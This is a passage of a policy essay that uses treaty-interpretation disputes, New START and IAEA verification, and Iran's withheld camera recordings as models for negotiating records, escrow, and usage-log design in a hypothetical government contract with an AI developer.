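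Nunn concluded that spring that the record and the 1972 hearings both supported the traditional reading. Testimony from Sidney Graybeal, one of the negotiators, helps explain how others had reached the opposite view. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Constitutional drama. Washington's wrangle over the meaning of the ABM Treaty*, Antonia Chayes, a critic of the administration, recounts that Graybeal told senators the Soviets had rejected an American draft that expressly barred future devices. He and his Soviet counterpart, Victor Karpov, then agreed on the ban anyway, he said, and expressed it by changing the treaty's definitions. If so, Nitze and Sofaer had described one stage of the talks accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion about how they ended. Sofaer had not consulted Graybeal. William Sims, the State Department lawyer in charge of studying the record, had also found for the traditional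 reading, and he resigned after his superiors dismissed his conclusions.

The administration kept pressing for the broad reading of the treaty. *Minutes of a Meeting*, a declassified paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, covers a White House discussion on February 3, 1987. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the narrow reading forced engineers to aim for a near miss when testing an interceptor. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to persuade Congress first, and he acknowledged that the defense secretary of 1972 had given the Senate the narrow reading. Reagan asked, "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" His advisers replied that Congress could cut the money. In May Sofaer published a further study, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* quotes him calling the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text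 and its negotiating history".

Congress ended the dispute in practice by barring any test that required the broad interpretation. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to the next arms treaty, on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The condition bound the United States to the "common understanding" of the treaty that the president and Senate shared at ratification, based on the text and on what officials had authoritatively told the Senate.

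A senator later wrote in The New York Review of Books that using the secret record had "resolved nothing". This is a little harsh, since Graybeal's evidence answered the best argument for the broad reading. But the public hearings of 1972 did at least as much to counter that reading, and everyone knew what was in them. The secret papers also soured the next negotiation. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), the Senate demanded the entire INF negotiating record, a "massive" compilation.

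The Soviets themselves supported the traditional reading. De Tar cites a Soviet statement from September 1972 and another from 1976, when Karpov explained that the definition of an ABM system included the word "currently" so that the treaty would also cover future systems. If both sides had signed a plain statement of this point in 1972, there would have been much less to argue about.

Some participants thought better definitions were the answer. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that lasers brighter than an agreed level could be tested on the ground but not in space. According to the Office's record of another conversation, John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had worked on the treaty, told Nitze that the real issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze compared the idea with the threshold the two countries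 already used to separate restricted radars from smaller ones, three million watt-meters squared, which combines a radar's power with the size of its antenna.

### The Camp David settlement freeze

A much shorter text led to a dispute after the Camp David summit of 1978. Late on September 16, President Carter and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, discussed a freeze on new Israeli settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. *Note Prepared by President Carter* records an agreed text under which Israel would build no new settlements "after the signing of this framework and during the negotiations". Carter took this to mean the negotiations over the West Bank and Gaza, which had no fixed end. Begin maintained that he had promised a freeze of only three months.

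The Israeli attorney general, Aharon Barak, had taken notes, which Stein (2023) published in translation. They contain Carter's proposal in nearly the same words, followed by Begin's reply: "I will think it over and let you know by tomorrow." Carter's record has no such reply. Barak stopped writing soon afterwards and edited his notes from memory four days later. Carter signed his own note on the same day.

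Carter told President Sadat about the freeze the next morning, before Begin had sent a written answer, and Sadat signed the accords partly on that basis. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* for September 26, Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, blames the misunderstanding on whispering and side conversations in the room. Barak's notes make Begin's version of that night somewhat more likely, but they also show Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asking what "negotiations" meant, and nobody wrote an answer into the text. Begin's letter of September 17 referred to negotiations for "the peace treaty". Carter wrote "which peace treaty" beside those words in the Office of the Historian's telegram of September 27.

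If Begin had initialed the two sentences that night, or refused to, Carter would have known what he could tell Sadat.

### When outside records count

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also covers any agreement the parties made in connection with the treaty, later agreements about its meaning, and later practice that shows a shared understanding. Article 32 allows interpreters to use the preparatory work, including negotiating records, to confirm that meaning. They can use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd result. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under these rules,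 thirteen years of Soviet and American practice should weigh more than one side's internal memoranda, which Biden and Ritch argue have almost no standing.

In the United States, the parol evidence rule applies to a contract between a government and a company when the parties have put their final agreement in writing. Neither party may then use earlier drafts or conversations to contradict the document, or to add terms to it if it is also complete. A merger clause states that the document is the entire agreement, which makes a court much more likely to treat it as complete. Courts still admit outside evidence to explain ambiguous words or to prove fraud or mistake, although they differ on how readily they will find a word ambiguous. The rule does not exclude evidence of what the parties say after signing.

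A merger clause can exclude promises that one side relied on. OpenAI reported that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, but the clauses OpenAI published do not contain this promise. OpenAI also wrote that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to Townhall. A modification might be a much smaller step than a new agreement. If the contract has a merger clause and does not itself bar use by those agencies, the affirmation may not be binding.

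The remedy is to list and rank every document that forms part of the contract. The latest signed amendment would usually come first, then the definitions and the usage policy, then the general terms. The OpenAI text needs this ranking because one sentence allows "all lawful purposes" while others prohibit some purposes that may be lawful. The contract should also state that signed minutes may help to interpret the text but may not change it. Any prime contractor between the agency and the developer should sign the same list.

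### Minutes, exceptions and refusals

Minutes are most useful if the parties write them while they still remember the meeting and have no reason to fight over it. Each side brings a notetaker, the two exchange drafts within a day or two, and a senior person from each side signs the result. Where they disagree, the minutes include both versions. The minutes also separate proposals from commitments, and joint commitments from one side's statements. Nitze raised this last distinction in later arms talks, according to an Office of the Historian memorandum. The Soviets had offered to cut the payload of their missiles by 50 percent in a "unilateral statement", and he doubted that such a statement was formal enough.

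Exceptions need their own register. Suppose the invented agency asks to profile 900 residents after a bombing, and the developer agrees. The entry would list the relevant clause, the project, the people who requested and approved the exception, its start and end dates, and whether it sets a precedent. If the two sides spoke by telephone, someone would write the entry within a day and both sides would confirm it.

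The developer should also record the requests it turns down, and why. Judges often treat how parties have carried out a contract as evidence of what it means. An agency might cite twelve approved exceptions to argue that the limit was never strict, but that argument is much weaker if the developer can also show thirty refusals. Refusals by the model belong in the usage log, since the register covers decisions by people.

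### Putting a transcript in escrow

Escrow lets the parties keep a full record without either controlling it. They first decide whether to make a recording or joint minutes, and announce the choice at the start of the meeting. Afterwards both sides check the transcript, note any passage they dispute, and sign the transcript.

They then compute a hash of the signed file, and each keeps a copy of the hash. If the sealed note were very short, containing only "three months" or "five years", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched. To prevent this, the parties add a long random string to the file before they hash it. Security officials also have to agree to let the hash leave the classified network.

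The parties give the file to a neutral custodian. For classified talks, the custodian must have the right clearance and approved storage, such as a retired judge whom both sides accept. The parties can encrypt the file and each keep half of the key, so that the custodian cannot read it alone. They then need to leave a spare key with a court or a second custodian, because otherwise either side could block release by losing its half.

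The contract sets out when the custodian may open the file. Sensible conditions are a written request from both parties, or an order from a judge or arbitrator after one party has named the clause in dispute. The custodian recomputes the hash in front of both sides and releases only the passages about the disputed clause, and only to people cleared to read them. US contractors generally have six years to bring a claim against the government, so the deposit should last at least that long after the contract ends. Any copy the agency keeps is probably a federal record, so the agency cannot simply agree to destroy it.

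The deposit does not cover informal conversations. It can also be useless in court if a merger clause excludes it, so the contract has to provide for its use.

### Whether recording chills frank talk

Negotiators have good reason to dislike recordings, because they suggest concessions they may withdraw, admit weaknesses in their own position and criticize their superiors. If they are recorded, they may make speeches for a future judge and do the real bargaining elsewhere. The Senate's demand for the whole INF negotiating record suggests the worry is realistic, since negotiators could no longer assume their notes would stay private.

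Agreed summaries avoid some of this because they record what the parties settled and what they left open, without attributing every remark. The White House meeting of February 1987 offers a little evidence that people can speak freely in front of a notetaker. Its minutes were not verbatim, and the participants were blunt about Congress and each other's plans. But they were colleagues in a secret meeting, and a company would probably be more careful with a customer that might later sue it.

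A summary loses the exact words, which matter when the dispute is about tone or who said something. The parties can also make it vague on purpose. Carter and Begin might have failed to agree on even a two-line summary at midnight, and demanding one could have put the summit at risk. A government buying software is seldom under such pressure, and if the two sides cannot agree on a summary of a prohibition, it is better for them to find out before the agency starts using the model. For most contracts, signed summaries should be enough, with a full transcript held in escrow only for the sessions where the parties settle the wording of the prohibitions.

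## How arms control inspectors check declarations

The hypothetical developer has the agency's promises in a signed contract but cannot see what the agency does with the model. Arms control inspectors have had a similar problem for decades, because they have to judge whether a country is keeping an agreement when that country controls most of the evidence.

Verification under most arms control treaties follows roughly the same steps. Each party first makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it has and where, which serves as a baseline. The party then notifies the others of every change, so they can calculate what should be at a given site on a given day. Inspectors visit some of the sites and compare what they find with the calculation. A difference may be due to a typing error or a hidden weapon, so the inspectors ask the party to explain it.

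A declaration is useful even when it comes from a party nobody trusts. Without one, inspectors would hardly know where to start in checking whether a country has too many missiles. If the country has listed 12 missiles at one base, with their serial numbers, inspectors can go there and count them. A government that wants to cheat also has to invent figures that agree with each other, with its earlier declarations, and with what a rival's satellites can see.

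### New START

The United States and Russia used this system under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Under an earlier treaty, the two sides had assumed a certain number of warheads for each type of missile. Under New START, they counted the warheads actually on each missile, which is hard to do from a satellite.

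Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other a complete, updated database of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases every six months, according to a treaty summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, like a serial number. Between updates, the two sides sent notifications when they moved a missile, changed its status or destroyed it. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its Votkinsk factory, and notify the United States again when the missile arrived, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

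Identifiers and notifications together let each side follow individual missiles. If Russia had reported moving missile 417 from a base to a repair depot, and American inspectors then found it still at the base, Russia would have had to explain. It would also have had to explain any missile whose number was not in the database. Without the numbers, inspectors could only have compared totals, and a country could have passed off an extra missile as a declared one.

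Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Eight were for places such as storage depots and former bases, partly to confirm that nothing undeclared was there. The other ten, called Type One inspections, were for operational bases. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Because the host declared first, it had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

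Inspecting only ten missiles a year is much more likely to reveal widespread cheating than minor cheating. If a country had 400 deployed missiles and had secretly added a warhead to 40 of them, inspectors choosing ten at random each year would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one altered missile in the first year and a nearly 90 percent chance over two years. If it had altered only one missile, the chance in a year would be 2.5 percent. Real inspectors chose a base first and then a missile, so the actual odds were somewhat different, but they would still have struggled to find a single extra warhead.

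In 2011 each side used all 18 of its inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives totals of 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications as of early 2021. Notifications later passed 25,000, but there were no more inspections. Some of the figures exchanged were wrong. In 2014 Russia corrected its launcher total from 906 to 905, and the State Department published the new number. Treating every such error as cheating would discourage people from correcting them.

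The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in the second half of 2022, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28. The United States withheld its data from March and its notifications from June.

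After that, American officials could say much less about Russian warheads. For 2024, the U.S. State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgment came from "national technical means", a country's own satellites and other intelligence tools. The State Department complained that it no longer had a baseline because Russia was not declaring a figure to check. It admitted that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, as the sampling odds would suggest.

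New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to respect its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not formally reply. On February 11, Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty still had no replacement in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

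### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Missiles come in whole numbers, but much of this material is powder or liquid that a plant has to measure. The agency's basic method therefore resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

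Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 45 kg and ships 50 kg. Its books should show 115 kg. At the end of the year, the staff measure everything and inspectors check a sample of the measurements. The measured total is 114.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. This may mean nothing, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and every scale has some error. If these causes commonly produce gaps of up to 1 kg, the inspectors have no strong reason for alarm.

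The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. A gap of 0.8 kg is a tenth of a significant quantity. But at a plant ten times as large, with instruments of the same relative accuracy, ordinary errors could produce a gap of 10 kg. An operator there could remove enough plutonium for a bomb without causing a suspicious gap, perhaps by taking 700 grams a month for a year.

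Operators can also falsify their records or the stock itself. The IAEA lists several methods, including overstating shipments, replacing real fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. To detect this, inspectors can compare the sender's records with the receiver's, measure items as well as count them, and visit several plants at the same time.

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. One type of IAEA seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's latch. The agency records the random marks inside each cap before using it, and when inspectors bring the cap back, staff compare the marks to check whether someone has substituted another seal. Cutting the wire is easy but difficult to hide from the agency. Cameras photograph places such as fuel storage ponds at intervals. They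 help only if the agency can get the recordings, which Iran began withholding in 2021.

How often inspectors return depends on how quickly a country could make bomb parts from nuclear material it had taken. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days with plutonium metal and one to three months with plutonium in used reactor fuel, so annual visits would be far too infrequent to give warning of either.

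### When a declaration leaves something out

These checks work best for material a country has declared. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at a research center the agency already visited. In 1993 the agency began to strengthen its ability to check both the accuracy of a declaration, which it calls "correctness", and its completeness. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

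North Korea was an early test of whether inspectors could check a declaration. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, about one percent of a significant quantity, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, including surface wipes, from the laboratory where the work had taken place and sent them for analysis.

North Korea had apparently not allowed for the fact that one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so inspectors can use the ratio between the two to work out when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several separations over several years. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as the product.

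The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. Examining the waste could have helped to estimate the amount, so in February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it believed North Korea stored waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

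South Africa's declaration held up much better. The country joined the same treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The agency then had to determine whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made, including in years when no inspectors were present.

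The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on old operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant to check the country's declaration of its nuclear material. Enrichment splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235, the form that weapons need, and a leftover stream with less. The uranium-235 in the two streams should add up to the amount that went in. The first calculations left an apparent gap, so inspectors studied the plant's history in more detail, interviewed former staff and visited weapons sites. In September 1993 the agency reported that the amount of enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

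This was a judgment of consistency. It depended on South Africa's cooperation, and there was considerable uncertainty in figures that were up to 15 years old. The government had destroyed many documents about the weapons' design and manufacture. But staff had kept the operating records to run the plant, long before anyone expected to show them to inspectors. It would have been very hard to forge years of records that matched the physical waste.

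Iraq eventually could not prove that it no longer had weapons. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under supervision. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed many of the rest, with no inspectors present and without adequate records.

How much inspectors could reconstruct depended on what was left. Missiles leave engines and other metal parts, and the UN eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union. Liquids were much harder to account for. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 liters of anthrax and had destroyed its stock in 1991. Inspectors could find traces in the soil where Iraq said it had dumped the liquid, but they could not work out how much had been dumped.

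An old air force document also cast doubt on Iraq's declaration that it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. The document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that the possibility remained. The United States and its allies invaded the following month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991.

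Better records might not have prevented the war. Until 1995, Iraq had denied having a biological weapons program, so many governments would have distrusted any document it produced. Still, a log of what Iraq destroyed, made that day with an outside witness, would have given inspectors something to compare with the remains.

### Confirming a fact without seeing the secrets

Inspectors often have to confirm one fact at a site that also holds secrets unrelated to the agreement. Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them confirm that fact. During a New START warhead count, for example, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to tell how many there were.

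The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed rules. A country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, so that it can't avoid scrutiny just by calling a room secret.

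The warhead covers worked in practice for nine years, but the rules for challenge inspections have not been tested, because no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. It is therefore uncertain how a government would behave if inspectors asked to enter a building where it was breaking the rules.

The results of an inspection can also be disputed, especially if they depend on laboratory analysis. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, therefore splits the samples it collects so that the inspected country can keep a portion to test for itself. If the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, they must be examined by at least two laboratories, which qualify by passing regular tests.

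The OPCW also sends the laboratories blanks, which contain none of the suspected chemical, and control samples whose contents it knows. The laboratories cannot tell which samples are real. If one reports a nerve agent in a blank, the OPCW knows that something has gone wrong at that laboratory.

These controls became public after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical agent, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW's director-general answered that an ingredient of BZ was in a control sample that the OPCW itself had prepared. He could say this because his staff had recorded which sample was which. The explanation did not persuade Russia, but other governments could see why the chemical was there.

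### What carries over to AI use

The invented agency could follow the same order. It would first declare which offices use the model, how many copies are running, the version of each copy, and the purpose of each project. It would then report changes within, say, 48 hours, and state each office's daily number of requests before an auditor chose which offices to examine. As at a missile base, the agency would have to commit to all the figures without knowing which ones the auditor would check.

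A similar material balance works for requests. If the cloud host counts 1,000,000 responses in a day and the offices' declared totals add up to 996,000, 4,000 are unaccounted for. Computers count exactly, so measurement error can't hide a small number of undeclared requests. Some gaps will still be innocent, because software may resend a request after a failure or engineers may run tests overnight. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as one request.

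In most countries with safeguards, the IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing nuclear material "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb. A contract could similarly make it a breach to leave more than a certain number of requests unexplained for 30 days. The developer would not have to show that the missing requests involved surveillance, which it usually could not do. The penalty would have to be modest because most of these failures would probably be accidents.

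The significant quantity has no obvious equivalent in a usage policy, which a single request can break. The eight-kilogram figure comes from physics and engineering, but the parties to a contract have to choose a threshold themselves. The agency and the developer could, for example, set a limit of 200 residents in 30 days. Auditors who sample the log would then have about the same chance of finding a violation as the missile inspectors. They would probably notice an office that profiled people every day, but could easily miss one that did so once.

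A more serious difference is that requests leave no physical trace of what they contained. North Korea's plutonium held evidence of its history, and Iraq's missiles left engines in the ground. If an administrator deletes a request and its response, there may be nothing to analyze. An electricity bill doesn't show whether the computers produced a list of residents or a translated weather report. Evidence about use therefore has to come from records that people or software make at the time. South Africa's experience suggests also keeping ordinary operating records, such as billing data and counts of network traffic, because the staff who produce them have other reasons to keep them accurate.

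Another problem is that a model's weights can be copied. A unique identifier works on a missile because the missile can be in only one place. Every copy of the weights has the same hash, so an auditor can use the hash to check which version is running but not to find out how many other copies exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping the weights from leaving a data center and monitoring the center closely. A classified network is already fairly well suited to this, since its administrators control what leaves it and know what hardware they have. An inventory of that hardware would at least give auditors an upper bound on how many copies could be running there.

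*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of treaties between states as the IAEA does, into checking declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones. A contract between a government and its AI supplier is easier to verify in some ways, because the agency wants the model to work, the developer wants to be paid, and a court can order either of them to produce documents. No court could realistically do that to Russia or the United States under New START.

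In other ways the developer is worse off than a rival state. When Russia stopped sending data, the United States could withhold its own and still watch Russian bases by satellite. A company has nothing comparable to withhold except its product and support, and spying on a classified network would be a crime. If the agency stopped making declarations, the developer would have only the last one, which would become less reliable every week. The contract should therefore state in advance what happens if declarations or inspections stop, even for an innocent reason such as a pandemic, and set a deadline for resuming them.

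## Choosing what to log, who keeps the log and for how long

Requests leave no physical trace, so nobody can later recover details that the software did not record. The agency and the developer therefore have to decide before the first request what the software will record, who will hold the log and when anyone may delete it.

### What each entry should contain

A usage log can include the request, the response, the user, the stated purpose, the model version, any actions the model took with software tools, and any refusal. Several of these are harder to record properly than they seem.

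The logged request should include everything the model received, which is usually more than the user typed. A prime contractor's product may add standing instructions and several pages from a database before passing a question to the model. If an analyst typed "Which of these should we look at first?", an auditor with only those words could not tell whether "these" were six suspects or six thousand residents.

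The user field can mislead for a similar reason. Some products send every request to the model under one shared account, so a log made at the model's end would show only one user. To distinguish users, the product has to pass on an identifier for each person. The agency can use code numbers and keep the list of names itself, which protects intelligence officers' identities but still lets an auditor count each person's requests.

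To record users' stated purpose, the agency could make them choose a project from a list at the start of each session. Many people will pick whichever project is at the top, so the choice is weak evidence of what they were doing. It is still worth recording because it connects their requests to a project's written authorization.

Tool actions matter when the agency uses the model as an agent that carries out tasks by searching databases or running programs. The model might search the phone records of 40,000 people and then respond with one sentence about an updated spreadsheet. The log should therefore include each search and the number of records it returned. That number could be the best evidence that the agency breached the invented contract's limit of 200 residents in 30 days.

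The log should distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a separate filter, because different companies may control the two. It should also record the model version with each refusal. A version field would have shown immediately that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from commercial Claude. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) advise contractors to document when commercial models decline government-relevant queries, because the record could later be evidence of the technical limits they faced.

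### Full text or metadata only

Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as the user, time, length, project and model version. A log of metadata alone can settle some disputes. It can show which model answered, how many requests an office sent, and whether a particular unit used the model on the night of an operation, but not what the unit asked for.

In the invented dispute, metadata might show that one office sent 300,000 requests of nearly equal length in a week, and that each led to a search of a phone database, which would strongly suggest bulk processing. But the names in the requests could belong to foreigners or to residents listed in a court order, and only the text of the requests would settle that. Even the full text would not help with the other kinds of disputed fact, such as what somebody promised at a meeting.

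Storage space is a weak reason to leave the text out of the logs. At 10 KB a request, enough for roughly 1,600 words, the agency's 1,000,000 daily requests come to 10 GB a day, or about 3.65 TB a year. Six years of logs would take up about 22 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. Logging only metadata, at 500 bytes a request, would reduce the daily total to 0.5 GB, but that saves too little space to matter much.

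Agents could make the log much larger. If 5 percent of requests were agent tasks that each produced 1 MB of searches and results, the log would grow by nearly 60 GB a day, or about 22 TB a year. The agency could still afford that much storage, and it could save space by storing a long document once and recording its hash each time someone used it.

Secrecy is a better argument against logging full text. A complete log gathers an agency's questions, drafts and mistakes in one place, where a spy or a disgruntled administrator could copy them all. Under US rules, a collection of unclassified items can be classified if the items together reveal something secret.

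Metadata is less sensitive but can still be revealing. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, lists abandoned tasks, patterns of refusal and a spike in activity at one agency, any of which may expose the agency's priorities or gaps in its abilities. An outsider could learn a good deal from a sudden rise in requests from an office that studies one country. For most classified work, the agency should record the full text, keep it on its own network, and give the developer only daily totals broad enough to hide such patterns.

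### Who could alter, withhold or leak the log

Any custodian of the log poses some risk. The agency already knows what its requests contain, so letting it keep them adds little risk of a leak, but it also has the most reason to delete an embarrassing entry. The developer has less reason to delete such an entry but adds more risk of a leak.

| Custodian | Could it alter the log? | Could it withhold the log? | Could it leak the log? |
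|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Yes, if its administrators control the logging software | Yes, and it may cite secrecy | Yes, though it holds the content anyway |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it could use the content commercially |
| Cloud host | Yes, if it administers the software | Yes, perhaps at a customer's request | Yes, unless the agency encrypts the log first |
| Neutral body | Yes, with less motive | Yes, by breaking its terms | Yes, as a new target for thieves |
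| Split custody | Only in its own part, or by agreement with the others | Yes, if the others need its part | Only what it can read |

The cloud host often has a commercial interest in the result, so it is often not a neutral referee. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. All three also sell a great deal to the government. The host's billing count of responses is still a useful check on the log.

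A neutral body would need cleared staff and a secure building, and would be slow to set up. Splitting custody is more practical. The agency could keep the readable log and send an encrypted copy to a neutral custodian each night, under the same kind of escrow terms as the negotiating transcript. The developer would hold daily hashes so it could detect later changes. Anyone who broke into the custodian's building would get only unreadable files, and the evidence would survive even if the agency deleted its own log.

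### The recordings Iran kept

In 2021, Iran and the IAEA tried letting the inspected country hold the evidence. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It had also let the IAEA install cameras in places that ordinary safeguards did not cover, such as workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief.

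The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a temporary agreement with Iran in Tehran on February 21, 2021, two days before the monitoring was due to end. The cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and the agency would not see them. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions in that time, and erase them if it did not.

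In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month. The extension lapsed on June 24 with no deal on sanctions, and Iran did not say whether it would renew the arrangement. The day before, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran then removed all four.

The other cameras still needed new storage media. On September 12, Grossi and Iran's nuclear chief agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the media, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides. But Iran kept the inspectors out of the Karaj workshop until December. When it showed them the damaged cameras, the storage unit from the destroyed one was missing.

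The recording ended in June 2022, when Iran removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's board criticized it over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency later reported that it had lost its unbroken account, or "continuity of knowledge", of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Iran had still not released the older recordings when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

The stopgap was probably better than turning the cameras off in February 2021, because an early deal would have let the IAEA fill the gap in its records. But release depended on a political settlement, so Iran could use the recordings as leverage and had little reason to release them first. The only copies were also in Iran. A government agency and an AI developer should keep a second copy elsewhere and tie release to a date or a judge's order, whether or not they have settled their wider dispute.

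### What regulators require

US securities regulators have decades of experience with records that a firm might later want to change. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and some other records for six. From 1997, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing them.

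Since 2023, a broker may instead use a system with a complete audit trail that records every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must be able to recreate the original record. The rule also requires a senior executive or an outside firm with independent access to the records to promise the regulator in writing to produce them if the broker does not.

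An audit trail would suit the invented agency, except that security staff would have to completely remove any top-secret text typed into a network cleared only for secret information. The log should keep the hash of the removed entry, the time, and the name of the official who ordered the removal. Otherwise, officials could easily delete awkward requests and claim it was a security cleanup.

Evidence can be lost when a recording is kept only briefly, as has happened with cockpit voice recorders. Many US airliners have carried recorders that keep only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. Congress ordered a change to 25-hour recorders later that year.

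The rules on using cockpit recordings are as useful an example as the rules on keeping them. US accident investigators may publish a transcript of the relevant conversation but not the audio, and the aviation regulator may not use the recording to fine a pilot or suspend a license. These limits give pilots more reason to tolerate a microphone. The invented contract could bar managers from using the log for performance reviews, so that analysts have less reason to avoid the model.

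The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for policing, border control and hiring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organization using the system. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so a developer with no access to a classified network would have no logs to keep from a system running there.

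Article 12 does not generally require logs to include the full text of requests, but it is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. This list would suit a surveillance dispute fairly well, although it omits the input for searches that found nobody.

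These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If a police force borrowed a military system for ordinary investigations, the act would cover that use. The parties would have to write their own rules for the classified network.

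### The GSA clause

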